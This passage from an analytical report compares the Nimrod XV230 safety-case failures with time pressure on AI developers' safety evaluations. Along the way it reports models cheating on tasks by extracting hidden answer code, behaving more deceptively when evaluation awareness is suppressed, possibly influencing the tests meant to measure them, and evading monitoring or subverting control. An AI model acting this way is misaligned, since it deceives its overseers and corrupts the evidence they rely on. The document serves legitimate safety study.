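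The 30-year record was also weaker evidence than it sounded. XV230 entered service in October 1969, but it got the SCP duct about ten years later and the permanent refuelling equipment about ten years after that. When work on the safety case began in 2001, the combination of parts that probably caused the fire had existed for only about 12 years. Parts also wear out with age, so a good record in the 1990s is a less reliable guide to the following decade.

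More time would not have corrected the assumption that the aircraft was safe. A team that believes this has no reason to spend an extra month looking for ways the aircraft could catch fire. The assumption may also have caused some of the haste, since a company that expects a task to be a formality will give it a small budget and few of its best people. It is therefore hard to say how much of the damage came from haste alone.

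Haste may explain why BAE Systems hadn't finished analysing the hazards, but it doesn't explain why the company hid this from its customer, the ministry, at the handover. If BAE Systems had reported how many hazards it still had to analyse, the ministry could have paid for more work or restricted how crews used the aircraft in the meantime.

The project team was under a different kind of time pressure, which Haddon-Cave traces to the 1998 defence review in *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the Review. After the defence review, the ministry set its logistics organisation a goal of cutting output costs by 20 per cent in about five years. A programme to reduce staff by 20 to 40 per cent began in 2002. During the same years, the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan increased the demands on the fleet, and delays to a replacement aircraft kept the old Nimrods flying longer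 than planned.

An internal review of the fleet had warned in July 1998 of low staffing, declining experience and a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands. The reviewers asked for "highly attentive" management. Officials dismissed the concerns as emotive, "crew-room level" comment that lacked evidence.

Officers described the project team leader's job in these years as "awesome". Baber told Haddon-Cave that his superiors sometimes supervised him too little, and that he felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed the level of senior officers above him from the chain of responsibility for airworthiness. Haddon-Cave concluded that pressure to cut costs and reorganise had distracted Baber and a colleague from the safety case. He thought this partly explained their failures but did not excuse them.

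A project can therefore run short of time even when its deadline is years away, if the people in charge have too many other duties. Extending the Nimrod schedule wouldn't have solved this unless the ministry had also reduced the project team's workload.

The website *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)* disputes Haddon-Cave's dating of the failings from 1998 and defends Baber. If the failings began earlier, the cuts explain less of what went wrong. Haddon-Cave was also investigating a single accident after the event, with no similar project for comparison. His findings are strong evidence that BAE Systems handed over unfinished work and that others approved it without checking. The claim that better work would have saved the aircraft is a judgment, but a plausible one because H73 was on the list.

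### How haste damages a safety case

The Nimrod record shows several kinds of damage that a hurried producer could also do to a safety case for an AI model.

A team near its deadline can clear its list of open hazards by categorising ones it hasn't studied, because assessing a hazard may take weeks and choosing a category takes minutes. Leaving a hazard open is more honest, but that also fails if the next team treats "further work required" as somebody else's job. The Nimrod project team inherited hazard H73 from BAE Systems without the analysis needed to judge it, then gave it a category, which made the entry look finished.

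People also choose evidence that fits the conclusion, though not necessarily on purpose. If a team expects to find that a system is safe and has only a week, it will start with whatever is easiest to collect. For the Nimrod, that was the long flying record. According to *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, the ministry did not monitor trends in fuel leaks or analyse past duct failures. Both would have taken more effort, and either could have shown that the aircraft was becoming more dangerous.

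Copying an old argument saves even more time. A producer can legitimately reuse an argument from an earlier version of a system if nothing relevant has changed, but checking this takes work and is easy to skip because the copied text already reads well. People who believed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" applied a conclusion about the early aircraft to one with new ducts and refuelling equipment. A developer would make the same mistake if it copied the argument for one AI model into the safety case for its successor without testing whether the successor behaves as well as the original.

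Finally, people sign the safety case without reading it, and a signature doesn't show how carefully the signer read the document. If the customer and its adviser each rely on the other's signature, both organisations approve the safety case without checking it. This is worse than having no signatures, because a decision-maker further up sees two approvals and may reasonably become more confident.

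These faults can also occur without a deadline, so finding one doesn't prove that the producer was rushed. The Nimrod reviewers, for example, may have failed to read the reports because they thought the aircraft was safe and the exercise was a formality.

### Responses from the companies and the ministry

In its first public response, BAE Systems said in an emailed statement that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

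The company had some basis for this. Enemy forces cut short the investigation of the crash site, and most of the wreckage later disappeared, so the ministry's board of inquiry had to rely on photographs and recovered recording equipment. However, Haddon-Cave noted that British and American air safety agencies had confirmed the board's main conclusions. He considered three possible sources of the fuel and was confident that the hot duct had ignited it. Uncertainty about the fuel therefore does little to excuse the failure to assess H73, which concerned the duct.

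On 29 October 2009, the day after the Review came out, BAE Systems accepted more of the blame. Its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009) acknowledged failings in how the company had applied its internal procedures between 2001 and 2004, took full responsibility for them and apologised unreservedly. The company apologised for failing to follow procedures, but Haddon-Cave had accused it of deliberately withholding information from its customer. He had also called it "a company in denial" throughout his review, according to News Sniffer's *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*.

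QinetiQ said it wanted time to digest the report before responding in detail, and would seek to learn from it. Defence Secretary Bob Ainsworth apologised again on behalf of the ministry and the RAF. Wired-GOV quotes him as saying the inquiry had identified key areas "where we have failed in our duty".

### Haddon-Cave's advice and what the ministry adopted

Haddon-Cave judged the ministry's whole approach to safety cases to be "ineffective and wasteful". He recommended that the ministry write them in-house and make them more focused, proportionate and relevant. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", to remind their authors to manage risk rather than assume safety. These differ from the risk cases that some researchers propose for AI, in which a third party argues that the system is dangerous.

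In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) criticised the outsourcing of the Nimrod safety case, which had produced a lot of paperwork declaring the aircraft safe when it plainly was not. His six principles for better safety cases include keeping them succinct, "home-grown" and light on documents.

A home-grown case has the advantage that its authors know how people use the system. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, published by the regulator that the government created after the Review, the Military Aviation Authority, makes the operator responsible for identifying and managing risks because the operator understands the system. It cites Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster, a fire on a North Sea oil platform that killed 167 people in 1988. Cullen described a safety case as how an operator "demonstrates to itself" that its activities are safe.

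AI developers already follow Haddon-Cave's advice to write safety cases largely in-house, but this doesn't make the authors impartial. The four principles he recommended for military aviation as a whole were leadership, independence, people and simplicity, and he proposed an independent authority to run the new system.

A short document may take as much work as a long one, because the producer still has to assess every hazard and then needs more time to select what the reader must know. The regulator's manual distinguishes the safety case, which includes the full argument and its evidence, from the safety case report, which summarises them at one point in time. A decision-maker can read the whole report, and a reviewer can trace any of its claims to the evidence.

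The government replied to the Review on 16 December 2009. According to a presentation by the Military Aviation Authority (2014), the Defence Secretary accepted 62 of the Review's 84 recommendations in full and 18 in principle. He rejected four, including those to rename safety cases "Risk Cases" and to create a professional body for safety experts. The new regulator began work on 1 April 2010.

Defence Equipment & Support, the ministry's procurement organisation, credits the Review with far-reaching improvements in aviation safety and governance, though it is assessing its own ministry's progress. The Military Aviation Authority, the regulator, is less positive about safety cases in its manual. It found that they were too often just a store of evidence, with no coherent argument linking the evidence to the claim that the aircraft was safe. The teams that bought and supported the equipment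 often still led the work on safety cases, although the operators were supposed to own them.

Its audits also found that people understood safety cases poorly, especially while the ministry was acquiring an aircraft and bringing it into service. The measures later needed to manage the risks often limited what crews could do with the aircraft.

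## Time pressure on safety work at AI developers

No published inquiry into time pressure at an AI developer has had the kind of access to files and staff that Haddon-Cave had when he investigated the Nimrod. The strongest evidence available comes from developers' own documents, because a company has little reason to invent a shortage of time in its safety work. Former staff and outside commentators have also described the pressure, some from direct experience and some at second hand. The weakest evidence is inference from release dates, which are public and exact but don't show how anyone spent the time between releases.

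### Release intervals

Anthropic released five large models in just under four months of 2026.

| Date | Model | Days since the previous release in the table |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May | Claude Opus 4.8 | |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | 12 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 45 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 39 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 |

The gaps between releases shrank from 45 to 39 to 21 days after Fable 5, but Fable 5 itself came out only 12 days after Opus 4.8, so the trend depends on which release the count starts from. The table also leaves out smaller models, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5, a faster and cheaper model that Anthropic (2026) lists as another September release. Whichever day it came out, two of that month's releases were at most ten days apart.

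OpenAI's main releases were further apart. GPT-5.6 went live on 9 July, according to Forkast, and OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra 56 days later, on 3 September. Counting launches understates the work, though, because GPT-5.6 was a family of three models, which OpenAI covered in one system card. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but withheld it.

The time between launches limits how much effort a team can put into each model, even if work on one begins long before the previous one ships. Suppose 20 people produce the safety evidence for every model. A launch every 45 days leaves them about 129 person-weeks per model, and a launch every 21 days leaves 60. If the gaps shorten, the developer has to hire more people, do less work on each model, or find a way to get the same evidence with less effort. Which of these happened can't be determined from the release dates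 alone.

### David Robinson's essay and OpenAI's reply

David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches at OpenAI, resigned after three and a half years at the company. He explained why in an October 2026 essay in The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. According to The Indian Express, he wrote that as the company "sprints from one launch to the next" it fails to take the care he believes is needed.

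Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026) reports that, in an interview with Ezra Klein of The New York Times, he described frantic activity inside the company and staff stretched to their limits. He compared the work to a ballet because so many different functions have to come together. A safety report comes near the end of this work, since its writers need everyone else's results. If the launch date doesn't move, any earlier delay is likely to cut into the time for writing and checking the report.

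Robinson blames the pace on what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, releasing a system and strengthening the safeguards as problems emerge. He argued that this "guarantees periodic failures" (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*). A company that expects to finish its safety work after launch has less reason to allow time for it beforehand. Robinson said the method had worked well for chatbots but wasn't rigorous enough for agents that act in the world (WBOI, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). He also thought the pace made it nearly impossible to change the culture from inside (Tom's Hardware, *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*).

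Robinson led the writing of the system card for GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi, so he was well placed to see how OpenAI produced its safety reports. He is less of an authority on whether a particular test was adequate. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* points out that he is neither a programmer nor a data scientist, and that his team's job was to explain the technical teams' work to outsiders. His complaint is about the general level of care. Quantifying it would require knowing how many days and people his team had for each of the 12 reports, and which tests, if any, OpenAI dropped.

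He doesn't think more time would fix everything. thezvi quotes him as calling alignment a science problem, in which the obstacle is that "we don't know how", not a lack of resources or effort. If he is right, a longer schedule would improve the tests of capabilities and safeguards but leave a gap in the evidence about what the model will do when nobody is watching. He also said that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe, and giving existing staff another month wouldn't make up for that missing expertise.

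An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company doesn't let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or withholds models when it needs to slow down. Mint also reports that OpenAI is expanding its real-time monitoring and its work with outside evaluators. OpenAI did pause training and withhold a model in September, which partly supports the reply. But a company can pause after a serious incident and still allow too little time for safety work before its other launches.

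Some of Robinson's former colleagues also responded, thezvi reports. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of the critique "substantial and correct", meaning that safety engineering from other fields had not become established in AI. He was agreeing with the point about expertise and practice rather than the one about sprints. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, defended iterative deployment as a massive success. Roon argued that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, the company will have learned that by deploying it.

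Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI and regrets helping to spread the term, argued that some things can only be learned from experience, but that releasing a product with flaws the developer already knows about gets it out sooner without helping the developer learn faster. In a safety case, such a flaw is a defeater that the producer found before launch and left unresolved. More time could help with this kind of problem.

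OpenAI has also lost at least 14 senior people in 2026, by Infobae's count, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Mark Chen, a senior OpenAI executive, told WIRED that it was important for safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in launch decisions. He was commenting on a change of leadership, so his statement is only weak evidence that safety staff did not already have that role. Departures also slow each safety case, because new staff have to work out why their predecessors trusted a test.

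Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026) that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI are in the same race as OpenAI. She said all of them are improvising because there is no settled science of safe development.

### Admissions in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a passage on "evaluation integrity under time pressure". Staff had used the model extensively to debug the infrastructure for its own evaluations, analyse the results and fix problems. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use this access to influence the tests meant to measure it.

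Anthropic didn't consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6. It believed that its current training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own, and it had found no evidence of such goals. That finding is weaker evidence if the search relied on code the model had repaired. Anthropic expected the risk to grow, because teams on tight schedules may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

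The same card shows that tests were becoming less useful. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the scores above which Anthropic could no longer easily rule out that a model had crossed its next threshold for automated AI research. The company relied instead on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The model had also saturated all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, scoring about 100 per cent on one called Cybench, so Anthropic could no longer use them to track its progress.

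Another case came in September, when Mythos 5.1, the companion model to Fable 5.1, was tested on running influence campaigns. It scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. The company doesn't attribute this to its schedule, but a developer that releases a new model every few weeks has less time to replace saturated tests.

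Anthropic had also promised a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. It said it had prepared the report for Opus 4.6 by launch, but it published the report shortly afterwards. The decision-makers may therefore have read it before approving the launch, but the public couldn't check it until the model was in use.

Anthropic gave a near-final draft of the alignment assessment for Claude Opus 4.7, a later model, to Claude Mythos Preview, another of its models, and printed its review. According to that review, quoted in part in *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, the assessment "was assembled under real time pressure". The people who wrote it would have preferred more time for some open questions, particularly to explain their results on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested.

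Those results came from looking inside the model. When researchers suppressed its internal signals for being aware of an evaluation, the model behaved more deceptively, and the increase was larger than in recent earlier models. Some of its good behaviour in ordinary tests may therefore have depended on that awareness. Anthropic released the model without fully resolving the question, according to All Things How. The review also described the evidence from internal use as thinner than for some previous releases.

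A language model is an unusual source of information about its developer's schedule, but Anthropic published the model's review and said it broadly agreed with it. The review is the clearest admission so far that time pressure affected safety work, because it identifies which evidence suffered, and that evidence bears directly on whether the other alignment tests are valid.

Only Mythos Preview's system card gives a length of time. *Section 4a*, by hugobowne, describes a new 24-hour window for alignment tests. Anthropic's staff could not use the model in agentic tools until these tests had taken place. A team from alignment, interpretability and security ran about 12 sets of tests in parallel and found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. The most concerning behaviours emerged only later. The card has a separate section on the window, which covers its limitations.

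Running 12 sets of tests at once is a sensible use of extra staff, but it doesn't help detect behaviour that appears only after days or weeks of use. But the window was an extra check, so Anthropic was testing more before internal use than it used to.

That all these admissions come from Anthropic isn't evidence that it rushes more than its competitors. It may simply disclose more.

### How long outside evaluators have had

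METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before its release in August 2025, according to METR's report. METR didn't assess the model's alignment, biological capabilities or ability to persuade, but it didn't attribute these omissions to a lack of time.

METR (2026) listed what OpenAI had provided for GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of that family, but not how much time METR had to evaluate it. The list included the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The attempt failed because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

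The estimate depends on how METR treats the cheating:

- If cheating counts as failure, the time horizon is about 11 hours.
- If METR discards those attempts, it is 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If cheating counts as success, it is more than 270 hours.

METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. It relied partly on other test scores from OpenAI, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, to conclude that the model couldn't fully automate AI research.

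With more time, METR could perhaps have closed the loopholes and repeated the tests, though it didn't say so. If later models misbehave less, METR also wants to know whether they have improved or have learned to evade monitoring. It said that nobody can establish this in a traditional test before release because it takes deep access to the developer's internal systems. More time with ordinary access, such as eight weeks instead of four, therefore wouldn't solve this problem.

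Apollo Research also tested GPT-5.6 Sol. Forkast reports that the model mentioned being in an alignment test in 16 per cent of samples, compared with 43 per cent for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. The model may recognise tests less often than its predecessor, or it may only mention them less often. Researchers have to examine the model's internals to find out, and the Opus 4.7 team wanted more time for that kind of work.

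Governments have disclosed less. According to Forkast, the US government cleared GPT-5.6 on 26 June under a voluntary framework that provides for evaluations before release, and the model was released 13 days later. These dates don't show how long officials spent testing it.

In *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, the commentator thezvi wrote that outside testers now get "only days" of access, even at Anthropic, and that this isn't enough. His account is second-hand, since he wasn't one of the testers. He also expected that he would have been fine with the release if Anthropic had tested the model properly.

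### Reports from 2024 and 2025

Complaints about short testing predate the current pace of releases. In July 2024, OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held told The Washington Post that the company "didn't cut corners" on safety when it launched GPT-4o. Another representative, whom the newspaper didn't name, acknowledged that OpenAI had compressed the safety review to one week. Both statements appear in techyes' *Openai safety concerns agi*, a copy of an article from that month.

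According to EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*, the Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had cut its testing of some models from weeks to days. The page also says that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a technical safety report and that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, its equivalent of a system card. Google published the card later.

Documentation has improved since then, at least at OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish detailed system cards with their main models. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.7 is 232 pages long. But a longer document doesn't show that the tests behind it took longer. It also takes more work to write, possibly by people who would otherwise be checking results.

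### Whether continuous testing explains the short gaps

OpenAI's two statements about GPT-4o can both be true if its staff had done most of the work before the final week. Developers can now argue similarly that a short final window does not necessarily mean little testing, because they test throughout training, largely with automated tools.

Anthropic's account of Opus 4.6 indicates that much of the evidence used to assess the model existed before its final version did. Anthropic tested several versions during training, including "helpful-only" versions without safeguards, and then the final candidate. It compiled the scores from every version to assess dangerous capabilities, rather than relying on the last one. An internal team that stress-tests such conclusions reviewed the findings, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive then decided which safeguards the model needed.

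A short gap between models may also mean that little changed. The *Claude 4.1 System Card* explains that Anthropic's policy in 2025 required a new full evaluation only if a model was notably more capable, which roughly meant four times the effective computing power, or if six months of improvements had accumulated. Claude Opus 4.1 met neither condition, so Anthropic voluntarily ran automated tests only. In May 2026 Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 was no more capable overall than Mythos Preview and that the risk of catastrophe remained low. When a comparison like this holds, the producer can reuse much of an earlier argument. The 12 days between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 may only mean that two projects finished at about the same time.

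The explanation works less well for alignment, which can get worse from one model to the next. In July Anthropic called Opus 5 its most aligned model so far on its automated behavioural audit. Mythos 5.1, part of the next release 39 days later, regressed slightly on the same kind of audit. The automated audit picked up the difference quickly because the company already knows what to look for, but the worst behaviour of Mythos Preview emerged outside the planned tests.

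Automation also has a weakness that Anthropic admitted in its testing of Opus 4.6, when staff short of time used the model to repair the tests meant to evaluate it. Running a saturated test throughout training also adds very little.

Continuous testing therefore largely explains how Anthropic can produce capability results every few weeks. It gives much less reason to doubt that there was time pressure on the alignment evidence for Opus 4.7, because Anthropic itself agreed that the pressure was real and that questions remained open. The evidence that OpenAI rushes is weaker. A well-placed former employee says that it does, and the company replies that it slows down when it needs to. Neither has published the figures that would resolve the disagreement.

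### Evidence that would settle the question

Developers probably already have most of the records that would show whether continuous testing is enough.

| Record | What to expect if continuous testing is enough | What to expect if time is too short |
|---|---|---|
| End date of each test | Most tests end well before approval | Many end in the last few days or after approval |
| Version of the model | Staff repeat the important behavioural tests on the final version | Staff carry over results from earlier versions |
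| Tests that staff planned but didn't run | Few, for technical reasons | Several, because of the launch date |
| Person-weeks per model | Steady, or lower because tools now do the same work | Lower, with more questions left open |
| Open questions at approval | Later answers rarely change a conclusion | Later answers sometimes overturn one |
| Outside testers' access | Testers finish the work they planned | Testers report what they had to leave out |

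The list of tests that staff planned but didn't run would be especially useful, provided they wrote the plan before training began. If they write it afterwards, they tend to include only the tests they ran. End dates are less conclusive on their own, because some tests have to wait for the final version of the model even when a developer has plenty of time.

Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Such counts are a poor guide to whether a developer rushed its original tests, because closer monitoring also turns up more incidents.

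A developer could also test whether it allows enough time for safety work. After approving a model, it could keep the same team on the same safety questions for another six weeks and record every finding that would have changed the decision. If this turned up nothing over several releases, the original window was probably long enough. Anthropic unintentionally made a similar comparison with Mythos Preview, when later use revealed behaviour that its 24 hours of testing had missed.

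## How long safety cases and comparable reviews have taken

No AI developer appears to have published how much staff time a complete safety case took. Better figures exist for outside reviews, because reviewers often say how long they had and how many people took part. A review covers only part of the producer's work, so its length is a poor estimate for a whole safety case, but it indicates how much work a few claims can take.

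Most reviewers give a headcount and dates, not hours. The person-week figures below multiply headcount by duration and assume everyone worked full time, so they are upper limits for the people named.

### Apollo Research's assessment inside OpenAI

The most detailed plan comes from Apollo Research, which announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (16 November 2026) that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. This is at most about 104 person-weeks. The team wants to know whether OpenAI's models attempt "subversion", which means undermining the methods a developer uses to align or control a model or its successors.

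Under the terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo will assess four claims:

1. Training did not incentivise subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not elicit it.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

An even split would give each claim 26 person-weeks, but the claims need different kinds of work. For the first, Apollo has to study training data and compare checkpoints. For the second, it has to devise tests that a capable model doesn't recognize as tests. The third depends on records of what models did inside the company, which are only as good as the monitoring that produced them. If the fourth claim is false, a clean record doesn't prove much. Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on the remaining three claims.

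All four claims concern a single kind of danger. A safety case for a public release would also have to deal with users who want help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Still, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that developers must be able to make all four claims confidently to continue developing frontier AI safely.

Administration will take up some of the four months. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has protocols for agreeing the scope, working in a secure environment on site, settling disputes and disclosing findings. Assessors can also need longer than an employee would to arrange conversations with staff. If someone who isn't on an approved list contacts them, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program;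 researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet.

The scope may also have shrunk. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". This is a single report from a minor outlet, so it needs confirmation. If the report is right, the 104 person-weeks will cover much less than a verdict on four claims about OpenAI's models. The figure is also only a planned one, and Apollo could still finish late or use fewer people.

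Apollo's ordinary assessments before a model's release must have been much smaller. Its *Scheming research* page lists six models from three developers between 5 February and 9 July 2026, more than one a month, so it is unlikely that each had six people for four months. The list doesn't give staffing or durations, and an entry doesn't always mean a completed review. For example, Apollo declined to provide any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

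### Shorter reviews of AI systems

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has agreed to do a narrower, six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the review will start in early December 2026, and Transluce's staff will have access to a handful of models, selected evaluations, a large number of transcripts and the documentation for OpenAI's safety cases. Transluce does not say how many staff will take part.

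Transluce and its staff take no money from OpenAI, which covers computing power, devices and workspace. OpenAI's spending will therefore not include the assessors' salaries, and a planner who based the budget for an independent review on that spending would set it too low.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, carried out a smaller review of OpenAI's internal monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August 2026. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organization sent one researcher. Two people for three weeks is about six person-weeks, and they produced a 61-page report for OpenAI. OpenAI was expanding the system while they worked, so they assessed it as it stood on 21 July and earlier.

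The tightest schedule was for the investigation that followed the attack by OpenAI's agents in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit at first had two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. If all three attended every day, they had 18 person-days there, or 3.6 person-weeks, plus any time spent on analysis elsewhere.

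The investigators had very little time on site for the amount of evidence. In its own August report, METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files exchanged among the agents. Each investigator would have had to read nearly 4,000 a day to finish them on site. The investigators instead delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

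From May to August 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, met the company roughly once a week, and sent it more than a dozen vulnerability reports, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI doesn't say how many people the institute assigned. The developer's engineers had to be available throughout to repair safeguards between rounds of testing, so a schedule for similar work would need to include their time.

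Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in early summer 2025 to test each other's models, and both published their results on 27 August, two or three months later. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half, which covered sycophancy, whistleblowing, self-preservation, support for human misuse, and the ability to undermine safety evaluations. Anthropic used tests it had already built, so the two or three months exclude much of the work of designing and validating them. The paper has eight authors, but the author list doesn't show how much time each spent on the work.

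### Anthropic's risk reports

Review and revision of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report took 69 days, from the main draft to publication. This excludes the time spent gathering evidence and writing the draft.

The August 2026 report covered events up to 15 July, so Anthropic published it 17 to 47 days after its cut-off date. The pilot's interval included a review by METR, whereas the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested an outside review of the August report. The lack of an outside review may explain some of the difference. Anthropic may also have become faster with practice.

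Outside review can take longer than the interval between models. METR published its assessment of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 report in May, about three months later. METR presumably had other work during those months, so the figure is a guide to elapsed time rather than effort. A decision-maker who needs such a review before a launch should still allow for delays from the reviewer's other work.

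A full safety case would probably be much larger than these reports. In 2024, Anthropic sketched three hypothetical examples of arguments that a model is safe even though it might be capable of sabotage. It said a full case would need detailed experimental designs and quantitative assessments, and "could easily be hundreds of pages long".

The experiments would take most of the effort. One of the sketches relies on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. The developer would have to:

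- identify patterns of internal activity, called features, in every layer of the model;
- examine by hand those associated with deception or harmful plans;
- train three "model organisms", which are models made to misbehave on purpose, and check that the features reveal every instance of misbehaviour;
- test whether the real model acts differently when researchers alter its internal activity to convince it that nobody is monitoring it;
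- have a red team try to defeat the whole arrangement.

Several of these steps are research projects, so nobody can promise that they will succeed by a given date. Anthropic thought that none of its three sketches fully dealt with the risk of sabotage. Page count is therefore a poor way to estimate the staff time needed. At the rate of METR and Redwood's 61 pages in six person-weeks, a 300-page safety case would take about 30 person-weeks, which might be enough for the writing but not the experiments.

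EconoTimes also reports that Anthropic's researchers must now wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model. The comparable wait for Mythos Preview was 24 hours. Fourteen days is a minimum, and how much testing is done in that time will depend on how many people Anthropic assigns.

### Reactors, oil platforms and chemical sites

Older industries allow much more time. In Britain, a company can submit a new nuclear reactor design to a Generic Design Assessment, in which the safety and environmental regulators examine the design before considering a particular site. The assessment of the EPR, the French design being built at Hinkley Point C, ran from 2007 to December 2012. The assessment of the UK HPR1000, a Chinese design, took about five years, from January 2017 to February 2022.

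Those five years include work by both the company and the regulators. The company submits its safety case in stages, the regulators ask questions, and the company does further analysis to answer them. The designers had already spent years on both reactors before the assessment began, so the producer's total time is longer.

In December 2011 the regulators gave the EPR design interim acceptance but listed 31 issues that the companies still had to resolve. Resolving them took another year, which a schedule ending with the regulators' main findings would have left out.

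Offshore oil and gas has a shorter review. The operator of a British production platform must normally send its safety case to the regulator at least six months before operations start, leaving time for the regulator to read it and the operator to respond. The operator must then review the case thoroughly at least every five years. The same five-year limit applies to reviews of safety reports for Britain's most hazardous chemical sites. These are legal limits, so they don't show how much effort a typical company puts in.

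Regulators' charges would better measure the effort of review, since the British regulators of all three industries bill companies for assessment work. The charges would still leave out the companies' own staff, who do most of the work.

The Nimrod safety case, an older project whose total cost is known, cost a little over £400,000 across nearly four years. Assuming for illustration that an engineer cost £2,000 a week, that would have paid for about 200 person-weeks. On that assumption, Apollo's planned review of one kind of risk would take about half as much effort as the safety case for a whole aircraft. The Nimrod case was a failure, so its budget isn't a sensible target.

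| Work | What it covered | Elapsed time in weeks | Staff or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (planned) | Four claims about subversion | About 17 | 6 people; at most 104 person-weeks |
| Transluce at OpenAI (planned) | OpenAI's alignment evaluations | 6 | Headcount not given; no payment from OpenAI |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Internal monitoring system | 3 | 2 people; about 6 person-weeks |
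| Hugging Face investigation | One incident | 6 days on site | 3 people; at most 3.6 person-weeks on site |
| UK AI Security Institute | OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse | About 13 to 17 | Headcount not given |
| Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report | Review and revision of a finished draft | 10 | Two internal reviewers and METR; hours not given |
| Nimrod safety case | One type of aircraft | About 205 | Just over £400,000 |
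| EPR design assessment | One reactor design, before site approval | About 280 | Company and regulators together |
| UK HPR1000 design assessment | One reactor design, before site approval | About 265 | Company and regulators together |
| Offshore production platform | Regulator's review before operation | Normally at least 26 | Regulator bills for its time |

### Why the industrial figures don't transfer

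A reactor's design stays largely fixed for decades. If a plant runs for 60 years, a five-year assessment takes one-twelfth as long as the period it covers. For an AI model that its developer replaces after 45 days, the same proportion would be less than four days, which is too little time to do the necessary work. The developer therefore has to release models less often or find evidence that remains valid from one model to the next.

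Nuclear companies can reuse their work more easily than AI developers can. Once regulators have accepted a design, a company can build it at several sites and make a further case only for what differs between sites. An AI developer can't assume that as much will carry over from one model to the next, since a new model may be less honest than its predecessor, as GPT-6.1 Astra was.

The ways a reactor can fail are also better understood than the ways an AI system can fail. Engineers can calculate how a reactor core heats up when a pump stops and compare the result with experiments and decades of operating records, but no one can calculate from a model's weights whether it will try to deceive its developer. Tests are less reliable too, because a language model, unlike a pressure vessel, may behave differently when it is being inspected. The producer of an AI safety case may find that no valid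 test exists yet.

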